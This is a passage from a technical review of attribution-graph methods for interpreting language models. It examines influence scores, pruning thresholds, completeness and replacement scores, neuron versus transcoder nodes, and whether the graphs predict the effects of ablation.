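The example shows why an influence of 0.875 does not mean that removing this feature would remove 87.5% of the output.

If $F_1$ is set to zero, $F_2$ receives only the 1 from the error node. Its activation falls from 4 to 1, and its contribution to $Y$ falls in proportion, from 3 to 0.75. $F_3$ turns off, and the direct edge from $F_1$ disappears. The logit falls from 2 to 0.75, a drop of 1.25. If $F_2$ is set to zero instead, the logit falls from 2 to −1, a drop of 3. Influence ranks $F_1$ well above $F_2$, but ablating $F_2$ lowers the logit more than twice as much.

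The difference comes from $F_3$. With signs included, $F_1$ adds 1 to the logit directly and 2.25 through $F_2$, but subtracts 2 through $F_3$, for a net effect of 1.25. Influence adds the sizes, 1 + 2.25 + 2 = 5.25, and divides by the total size of the inputs to $Y$, which is 6. Unsigned paths can't cancel, so a path that lowers the logit increases a node's score as much as an equally large path that raises the logit.

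If the edge from $F_3$ to $Y$ were −3.25, the three paths from $F_1$ would cancel completely. The influence of $F_1$ would then rise to about 0.90, even though ablating it would not change the logit.

If the edge from $F_3$ were +2, influence and ablation would agree. The logit would be 6, and ablating $F_1$ would remove 5.25 of it, or 87.5%. Ablating $F_2$ would remove half. For simple features like these, influence is the fraction of the output that an ablation would remove if every edge were positive.

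Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero before normalizing. In the example, this gives $F_1$ an influence of 0.81 and $F_2$ an influence of 0.75, so the order is still wrong. $F_3$ gets zero influence, even though ablating it would double the logit from 2 to 4.

Keeping the signs would work better here. Dividing the inputs to $Y$ by their signed total, 2, gives $F_1$ a score of 0.625 and $F_2$ a score of 1.5, which match the ablations exactly. But signed shares become unstable when a node's inputs nearly cancel. If the inputs were 3, −3.9 and 1, the total would be 0.1 and the shares would be 30, −39 and 10. Absolute values keep every share between 0 and 1. They also keep strong inhibitory features in the graph, which is useful for deciding what a person should look at.

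Normalizing discards the size of effects as well as their sign. If all three edges into $Y$ were ten times weaker, every influence score would stay the same, but each ablation would change the logit by only a tenth as much. An influence score is therefore a share of the contributions traced inside the graph, not the amount by which the model's output would change. Researchers have to measure how closely the two agree on real prompts.

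### How much cancellation there is in real models

The example matters more if opposing paths are common. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that features in their graphs often affect one another through several paths, sometimes with different signs, but they do not quantify how much these effects cancel.

In a related setting, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split the logit of the predicted token into direct contributions from individual MLP neurons and attention channels (a channel is one number in the output of one head). Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total. In the main test model, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, they were twenty times as large.

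How the total is defined greatly affects how many components seem to matter. Oskin ranked the 46,080 components of the main model by contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The median over 115 predictions was 53 when the total was the signed sum, 11,974 when only positive contributions counted, and 23,971 when all contributions counted by absolute value. Setting negative contributions to zero therefore changed the count much less than switching to the signed sum.

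The count of 53 is small partly because of how it is defined. It includes only the largest positive contributions needed to reach 90% of the net, and leaves out thousands of smaller positive ones on the grounds that negative ones offset them. Oskin's ablations do suggest that the signed ranking identifies components that matter to the model's predictions. Removing the top 128 components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%.

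Oskin also compared the rankings by dividing the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. A high ratio means the removed components were specific to that prediction. The ratio was 3.6 for the signed ranking and 2.0 for the absolute ranking with four components removed, and 5.5 and 3.2 with 64 removed. The absolute ranking did worse because it also selects components that push strongly against the predicted token, and removing those can raise that token's logit.

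Cancellation was even more severe inside the model. About a dozen earlier components accounted for 90% of the signed input to a typical neuron, compared with many thousands when signs were ignored. This could be a serious problem for influence, which takes unsigned shares at every node along a path, not only at the output. However, Oskin's figures are for neurons and attention channels. Transcoders leave only a few hundred features active on each token, and these may cancel less.

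Even signed contributions predict the effects of ablation imperfectly. When Oskin removed between 4 and 64 of the top components, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components compensated for the rest. Restoring the signs would remove one source of error but would not account for this compensation.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues use influence to prune the graph in two steps:

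1. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the highest-scoring ones until they account for a chosen share of the summed influence of all nodes, by default about 80%.
2. Give each edge between the remaining nodes a score, which is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total. A logit node has no influence of its own, so its probability takes the place of its influence here.

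The score of an edge is the chance that the random walk uses it. The default thresholds remove about nine tenths of the nodes and typically reduce the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

Nodes that hold 80% of the summed influence can carry less than 80% of the influence on the output. In the example, $T$, $F_1$ and $F_2$ together hold 83% of the summed influence, so a researcher who keeps the fewest nodes that reach 80% would keep those three. Only two complete paths from the token to the output remain. One goes directly from $F_1$ to $Y$, with a strength of 0.167, and the other goes through $F_2$, with a strength of 0.375. Together they carry 54% of the influence on $Y$. The percentages differ because the summed influence counts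 a path once for every node it passes through, while removing any one of those nodes breaks the whole path.

Pruning has also removed $F_3$, the only feature with a negative effect on the output. All the remaining edges are positive, so a reader would conclude that $F_1$ simply promotes $Y$. Pruning has removed the error node too, so the graph appears to explain more of the computation than it does.

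On real graphs, Ameisen and colleagues measured what pruning costs with the graph completeness score, which is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens. They counted the pruned nodes as errors, so removing a node lowers the score. For a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "IASG", the results were:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
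| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes three quarters of the graph for a loss of 0.17, which is a good trade-off for someone who has to read it. The loss per node rises steadily as the graph shrinks. The 99 nodes between the first two thresholds account for 0.04 in total, while the last 28 account for 0.12. There is no obvious point at which to stop, so this table gives no special reason to choose 0.8 over 0.75 or 0.9. It also covers only one prompt.

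The defaults have nevertheless spread. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and so does *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which presents a way to group and label features automatically, uses a looser threshold and keeps features up to 95% of the total influence. This typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. Its glossary describes influence as signed, but its pipeline takes absolute values before ranking, so the sign does not affect which features are kept. Two circuits can differ in size simply because they were pruned at different thresholds.

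Influence can also determine which parts of a graph get built. When researchers trace only the most influential nodes of a long prompt, the software updates the influence scores during tracing and treats a node as an error until it has traced that node's inputs. The circuit-tracer library has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same limit because larger graphs use too much memory. A feature outside the limit never gets incoming edges, however low the pruning threshold.

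Training sparser transcoders is another way to get a small graph. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode compared this with pruning in a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, and found that combining the two worked best. As a rough guide, they suggest training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

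### The graph completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use influence in two scores for how much of a graph the features explain. The graph completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes that receive input and weighted by their influence. The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced along whole paths back to tokens, rather than ending at error nodes.

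In the example, the replacement score is the influence of $T$, 0.875, because the remaining 0.125 ends at the error node. For the completeness score, the only node with any input from an error is $F_2$, which gets a quarter of its input there. Weighting $Y$ by 1 and the features by their influence gives

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.875 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.333 \times 1}{1 + 0.875 + 0.5 + 0.333} \approx 0.95.$$

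Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. A path with three well-explained steps and one error at its start adds nothing to the replacement score, but the three well-explained steps still count towards completeness. Graph completeness is a different measure from circuit completeness, which requires an ablation and is better when it is lower.

The choice of score can change how two methods compare. For a prompt completed with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report nearly equal completeness scores for a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and one made with single-layer transcoders (0.78). The replacement scores differ much more, at 0.61 and 0.37.

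Path length probably explains most of this gap. If a fraction $c$ of every node's input is free of error, then about $c^n$ of the influence carried by paths of $n$ edges is free of error. For the average path lengths from the capitals prompt, this gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the real scores. The path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how small losses at each step can compound into a large one, and why shorter paths are an advantage even when the features at each step are no better.

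Both scores depend on more than how accurately the transcoders copy the model. The joint review used the replacement score as its main measure and found that adding a linear shortcut to single-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error without generally improving the score. The shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers along with useful information. Both help to match the MLP's output, but the part that came from errors doesn't raise the replacement score.

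The reviewers also fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A graph's score can therefore get worse even when the replacement model imitates the original more closely.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for graphs of whole conversations, in which each node can stand for a feature's average over one turn. On 300 test conversations, features trained for both single tokens and whole turns did better on the two scores than ordinary token features averaged afterwards. The jointly trained features had slightly higher reconstruction error on single tokens (0.167 compared with 0.162).

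Both scores have the same limits as influence. An error node of a given size lowers the scores by the same amount whether it pushes a feature's input up or down. A high score also doesn't show that the features describe the model's real mechanism, because the scores are calculated only from the graph's edges, without changing anything in the model.

When a user selects and groups features on the Neuronpedia website, the site reports variants of the completeness and replacement scores under the same names. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, these variants count only influence that comes from or passes through the grouped features. A feature the user leaves out therefore counts against the score even if the transcoder captured it perfectly, so a low score may reflect the user's selection rather than the transcoder's quality.

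## Choosing the nodes: features, neurons and larger components

The choice of nodes also affects what a graph explains. Researchers can use learned features, the model's own neurons, or whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and the same behavior can look quite different in each kind of graph.

For example, the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues made of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 contains "lookup table" features. One group is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Other features estimate the sum in parallel. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied models' internal vectors directly, found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. According to the joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. Training rewards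 a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so a transcoder can "shatter" a continuous shape into separate features.

The lookup features are not simply an artifact, though, because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. Before the nonlinear step, such a feature adds up one contribution from each number, so its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two. Some intermediate step therefore has to combine particular digits first. The same limit applies to neurons that add up their inputs in this way.

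### Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders

The earlier examples of a CLT giving shorter paths and a much higher replacement score than single-layer transcoders each came from a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the replacement and graph completeness scores over a set of ordinary text prompts. The biggest methodological improvement they found was switching from single-layer transcoders to a CLT. Adding more features also helped, with diminishing returns.

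The joint review repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs again generally did better, even against single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though the reviewers say the single-layer ones were not dramatically worse. CLTs also need far more memory. In a 12-layer model, a CLT feature has 6.5 output vectors on average, from 12 in layer 1 down to one in layer 12, while a single-layer transcoder feature has one.

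Shorter paths make a graph easier to read and less vulnerable to missing features. When a chain of similar features carries one concept through the layers, a single missing feature can prevent researchers from tracing the chain further back. A CLT avoids this by merging the chain into one feature.

Merging can hide how features reinforce each other across layers, as the Copenhagen example shows. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the original model, as they do in the single-layer graph, weakening the Copenhagen signal halfway through should also weaken what later layers add to it. The CLT graph would not predict this, because its layer 1 features write to those later layers whatever happens in between. Ameisen and colleagues do not establish which graph is closer to the original model, and a better replacement score does not settle the question.

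### Neurons before and after the down-projection

Using the model's own neurons as nodes requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons with learned features, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) argues that those comparisons measured neurons at the wrong point in the model.

Their main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, has a slightly more complicated MLP than the one described earlier. It computes

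$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The entries of $h$ are the activations of the neurons. The last matrix, called the down-projection, turns them into the MLP's output $y$.

Earlier work had treated the entries of $y$ as neurons. But each entry of $y$ mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, and each neuron's contribution is spread over the whole of $y$. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that $h$ works better because the nonlinear step acts on each of its entries separately, which makes the model more likely to use single entries for particular purposes.

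They tested it on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which takes "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to score the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuits. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, set the rest to their average values and measured faithfulness and completeness.

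The nodes were first scored with integrated gradients, which moves a node's value in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradients along the way. At similar levels of faithfulness and completeness, circuits made from $h$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from $y$. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

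### Scoring neurons with RelP

That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they had used for integrated gradients. RelP runs the model normally but calculates gradients as if several of its nonlinear parts were fixed:

- It treats attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants, as in the local replacement model.
- In SiLU, it treats the factor $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, so the function becomes a multiplication by a fixed number.
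- Where the MLP multiplies two entries together, it halves the gradient to each.

The last step is called the half rule. Suppose the two entries are 3 and 4, so their product is 12. The gradient for the first entry is 4, and multiplying it by the entry's value of 3 gives 12. The second entry also gets 12, so the total credit is 24, twice the product. Halving the gradients gives each entry 6, for a correct total of 12. Without the half rule, a path's score would double each time it passed through an MLP.

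A neuron's score is then

$$\text{score}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are its activations on the two sentences, $m$ is the logit difference, and the gradient follows these rules. When Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons in the original model, about 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAE features on MLP outputs only slightly, so neurons drew level with them.

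The circuit was less compact when measured by edges. Arora and colleagues calculated the direct effects between the top 1,000 neurons, then removed the weakest edges. The circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. RelP's direct effects still gave better circuits than integrated gradients or total effects, which include paths through other neurons.

To test whether people can interpret such circuits, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, not counting 12 that are always active. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched groups of features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the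 "Texas" neurons led it to name the capitals of other states.

The resemblance to Anthropic's graph is less surprising given the hand selection, since the researchers knew which steps to look for. A stronger result came from testing one "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. Changing that neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of them.

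### Why Anthropic's test of neurons came out differently

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. They set neurons whose activations fell below a threshold to zero, and tried a range of thresholds. For the attribution graphs, they chose the threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features of their smallest transcoders.

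Arora and colleagues object that this does not test simply using neurons in place of features. The threshold keeps very active neurons, while RelP keeps those that affect the behavior in question. A weakly active neuron can still matter if later parts of the model are sensitive to its output.

The two tests also differ in that Anthropic's thresholded neurons had to reproduce the model's predictions on varied text, while the 200 neurons only had to preserve the difference between singular and plural verbs. A neuron that behaves the same way on both sentences of a pair gets a score of zero, and the ablation leaves it at its average value, so the circuit doesn't have to include the rest of the model's knowledge of English. Another difference is that Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features and did not train a CLT on the same model.

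Both results can therefore be correct. Neurons may describe one narrow contrast compactly but be an inefficient way to reproduce everything a model does. A fairer test, which neither comparison runs, would use one model and one set of prompts, select CLT features and unthresholded neurons by the same method, and then ablate both in the original model.

### The neuron studies of November 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, proposed in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

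A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what activated each neuron and what later neurons did with its output. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest.

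Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description rules out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The study also includes random-direction baselines, which use arbitrary mixtures of neurons instead of single ones. A capable agent might write a convincing description of almost anything, so good descriptions favor neurons over other units only if random directions are harder to describe.

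In a reply published within three weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number rose with size in all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in Granite.

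The reply also points out that Goodfire had left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 8%, which is far too many for a readable graph. The contrast with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement supports the view that the sparsity of a neuron circuit depends heavily on how narrow the behavior is.

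Shone and Dunlap (2026), participants in Anthropic's Fellows program, examined what neurons add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

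This helps with reading a graph, because a neuron with a confusing set of inputs may still have a clear effect on what follows, but it does not make the graph small. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

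These findings and the older evidence could both hold if superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do, and that superposition in both would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers could use neurons as nodes for the MLPs but would still need learned features to describe the stream between them. This explanation would also fit the results of Arora and colleagues, who needed much larger circuits when they used the stream's individual entries as nodes.

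### One behavior in two sets of units

Researchers have used both neurons and CLT features to study how models complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, which makes the task a useful test case. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien identified neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones, so the dividing line moves when the starting year changes.

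Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, then tested them on about 100 prompts with different starting years.

The features were relevant to the task but did not work like the neurons. The one with the strongest edge to "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, and its effect did not clearly depend on the starting year. For example, it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years between 06 and 14, where it promoted answers from about 10 to 30. Goodfire suggests that similar features may exist for other ranges. The graph also led the researchers to features that track whether a number is odd or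 even, which they had not expected.

A set of narrow features could together produce the same moving boundary as the neurons. The CLT would then have split one general rule into many special cases, much as it did with addition, and a graph for 1711 would show only the cases relevant to that year. But the difference in units may not fully explain the difference in results. Goodfire selected its features from one prompt, while the 2023 study combined results from many. Goodfire's measure also counts only what a feature adds directly to the logits, so it misses any effect the feature has through later features.

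### Whole heads and MLP layers

Earlier circuit research mostly used much larger nodes. A graph of GPT-2 small's whole heads and MLP layers has only 156 nodes if it does not separate token positions, so researchers can patch every component in turn. This graph needs no transcoder and has no error nodes. Gradient methods work with these larger nodes too, including RelP, which Arora and colleagues also tested on graphs of heads and MLPs.

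The drawback is that whole heads and MLPs play many unrelated roles across different kinds of text, which Ameisen and colleagues give as their reason for using smaller units. A graph can show that a late MLP layer helps the model choose a later year without showing which years the layer promotes or what it responds to. An edge between two such components combines everything that one passes to the other.

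Large nodes also make ablations harder to interpret. Removing an MLP layer removes everything it does, so a large drop in performance may have little to do with the behavior under study. Patching between closely matched prompts reduces this problem.

Whole heads have one advantage over the features in a standard attribution graph. A head's node covers both where the head attends and what information it moves from there, so the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues could include the heads that influence where other heads attend.

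## Influence and causal effect: does the graph predict what ablation does?

An attribution graph can be accurate in three senses. First, the edges into each feature can sum to that feature's pre-activation. Second, the graph can predict the effect of changing a feature in the local replacement model. Third, it can predict the effect of making the same change in the original model.

The error nodes ensure that the first claim is always true. The second can fail because a change can push a feature below its threshold, or activate features that were inactive on the prompt and are therefore missing from the graph. Influence scores can also rank features wrongly even when every edge is exact, as the earlier example with $F_1$ and $F_2$ showed. But even perfect predictions about the replacement model would not establish how the language model itself works. Only the third claim concerns that mechanism,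 and testing it requires intervening in the original model.

### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model contains no transcoder features, so researchers have to convert a change in a feature into a change in MLP outputs. To multiply the activation $a_s$ of feature $s$ by a factor $M$, they adjust the output of layer $\ell$ to

$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}.$$

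Setting $M$ to 0 ablates the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses its contribution.

Cross-layer features complicate this because they write to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the output of layer 2 partly causes the output of layer 3. Adjusting layer 2 then already changes layer 3, so adjusting layer 3 as well counts the effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with a method they call constrained patching:

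1. Run the model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and apply the adjustment above to the saved MLP output of each one.
3. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in that range at their adjusted values and all attention patterns at their saved ones.
4. Let the MLPs after the range respond normally, and record what changes.

The MLPs inside the range have fixed outputs, so they don't respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change affects a feature in layer 3, fixing the outputs of layers 4 and 5 removes at least part of that feature's downstream effect. If the range reached the last layer, every later MLP would be fixed and there would be no response to observe. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range, so it includes these downstream effects. However, it relies on the transcoder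 to calculate them, and errors build up as it repeatedly converts between features and vectors.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that constrained patching is nearly certain to confirm direct effects. The intervention sends the source's output vectors along the same frozen routes that determine the edge weight, so it mostly repeats that calculation. When the patching range ends at the target's own layer, the result is guaranteed to agree with the edge weight.

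Suppose a graph has a chain in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a token's logit. Ablating A will lower B almost automatically. Checking whether C and the logit also fall is more informative, because that depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change.

### Ranking features by their effects

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence predicts the effect of ablating individual features. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the ablation. They then correlated the logarithm of this divergence with the logarithm of each of three scores: the feature's influence on the output, its direct edge to the logits, and its activation. Influence was the best predictor, followed by direct edges and then activation.

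This is good evidence that indirect paths carry information about which features matter, which supports using influence for pruning. It is weaker evidence about what each feature does. KL divergence has no sign, so a feature that supports the model's answer and one that opposes it can score the same. A correlation between logarithms mostly measures whether the order of magnitude is right. The alternatives were also basic, and a signed path score or attribution patching would have been a harder test, especially given how much Oskin's results improved when the ranking kept its signs.

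In a second test, again on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature and recorded how much every later feature's activation changed, as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the ablated feature's influence on the later one was 0.72.

The Spearman correlation of 0.72 means that one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72 squared is 0.52), not that 72% of the predictions were right. In scatter plots for three of the prompts, relatively few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. The researchers used the absolute size of each change because influence is unsigned. A pair could therefore count as a success even if the graph had an excitatory path between the two features and ablation revealed an inhibitory one.

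The choice of layers makes the 0.72 harder to interpret. For a feature in layer $i$, the intervention covered layers $i$ to $i+2$, a range that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. No MLP can react between the source and a target in the next few layers, so direct effects there are close to guaranteed, which should raise the correlation. The correlation could be lowered because influence also counts indirect paths through those layers, which the intervention blocks, and what the source writes after layer $i+2$, which the intervention leaves unchanged. The single average combines pairs with a direct edge and pairs connected only by longer paths. Separate figures would show how well the graphs predict knock-on effects.

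Features' downstream connections also seem to help predict which features will steer a model's behavior. Goel, Kauvar and Turner used them for this in preliminary work included in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026.

### Comparing the two models after a change

The tests above measure whether a score picks out the important features. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the complete internal responses of the local replacement model and the original model to the same change. They made the change at one token position, with attention frozen in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's normal activations from its altered ones, which gave one response vector per model.

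One layer after the change, the replacement model predicts the response fairly well but far from exactly. The predicted and actual responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. These two figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. For the largest transcoder, the similarity varied between about 0.6 and 0.8 depending on the layer and the type of change.

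The researchers tried three types of change: adding a random direction, adding the direction that a feature reads, and altering an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. Random directions may barely affect the model, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

Agreement worsened as the change passed through more layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but errors in its size could become catastrophic. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. When a change makes a vector longer, the original model divides it by a larger number, which limits the growth, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

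Larger transcoders produce graphs with better completeness and replacement scores, but they predicted the size of intervention effects less accurately and showed signs of predicting the direction slightly less accurately too. A higher graph score is therefore not evidence that the graph will predict interventions better.

Single-layer transcoders had broadly the same cosine similarities as cross-layer transcoders. Their error was lower one layer after the change, although it then grew slightly faster in the largest versions. Cross-layer transcoders have a much clearer advantage on graph scores than on this test.

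### Strong interventions and the choice of layer

These results seem to conflict with the case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effects. This is partly because the case studies used an easier test. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed a whole group of features with similar roles and checked whether other groups and the logits moved in the right direction. They also chose the intervention strength by experiment and, for each group, used the range of layers that reduced the logit most.

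The default factor was −1, which changes a feature's contribution twice as much as ablation does. A factor of −5 changes it six times as much. Features never have negative activations in normal use, so strong negative factors may put the model into states it would not otherwise reach.

In the "DAG" acronym example, one feature promotes answers with "A" in the second position. Steering it at −1 had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, but the researchers saw an effect when they increased the strength to −5. They argue that a weak result at −1 does not refute the graph. The feature was the only one in its group, compared with six in the group for the letter "D", and it acted on the answer indirectly through other features. They also suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features play the expected role.

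The range of layers ablated is also worth varying, because a short range leaves out much of what a cross-layer feature writes and a long one overwrites the feature's downstream effects. For example, the "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the graph is right, the effect should stop growing before the range reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range extends further.

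Some searching is therefore reasonable, but it makes a confirmation less convincing. Suppose an intervention has no systematic effect and is equally likely to raise or lower a logit in each of five ranges. If the five results were independent, at least one would show a drop 97% of the time. Real ranges overlap, so the chance would be smaller, but picking the largest drop would still exaggerate the effect. Trying several strengths adds to the problem. Researchers could fix the range and strength in advance, or run the same search on a comparison group of features.

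Predictions about what should not change are harder to satisfy by choosing which layers to intervene on. The graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two parallel routes to "basketball", one from "sport" and one from the name. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other route. Searching for the layers that most reduce the "basketball" logit would not automatically produce this pattern.

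The addition example gave mixed results. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 with 98 instead of 95. The features for the approximate size of the sum remained mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The final 8 seems explicable because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such matches and describe their validation as very coarse.

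Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov tested the approach more strictly in *DifFRACT*, using the image generator FLUX.1. They scaled selected features and let the rest of the model run normally, including attention and 38 later blocks that their graphs did not cover. They judged the effect on the finished image, so the features had to influence the output through a long series of steps.

In ten experiments, annotators compared images made from the same random seed with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which. One aim was to overcome the model's preference for giving an object a particular color. When the researchers matched the size of the intervention, intervening on features chosen from the graph did this more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active together. The second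 comparison suggests that the graph adds information beyond which features are active. The success rate may not apply to a typical graph, because the researchers looked through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs for testable hypotheses. However, they chose graphs before knowing whether the interventions would work.

### The same outputs by a different route

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs accurately and still calculate them differently. This is called mechanistic unfaithfulness, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case of it. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each number:

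$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly this solution. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognized $p$ and produced the whole answer at once:

$$y = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

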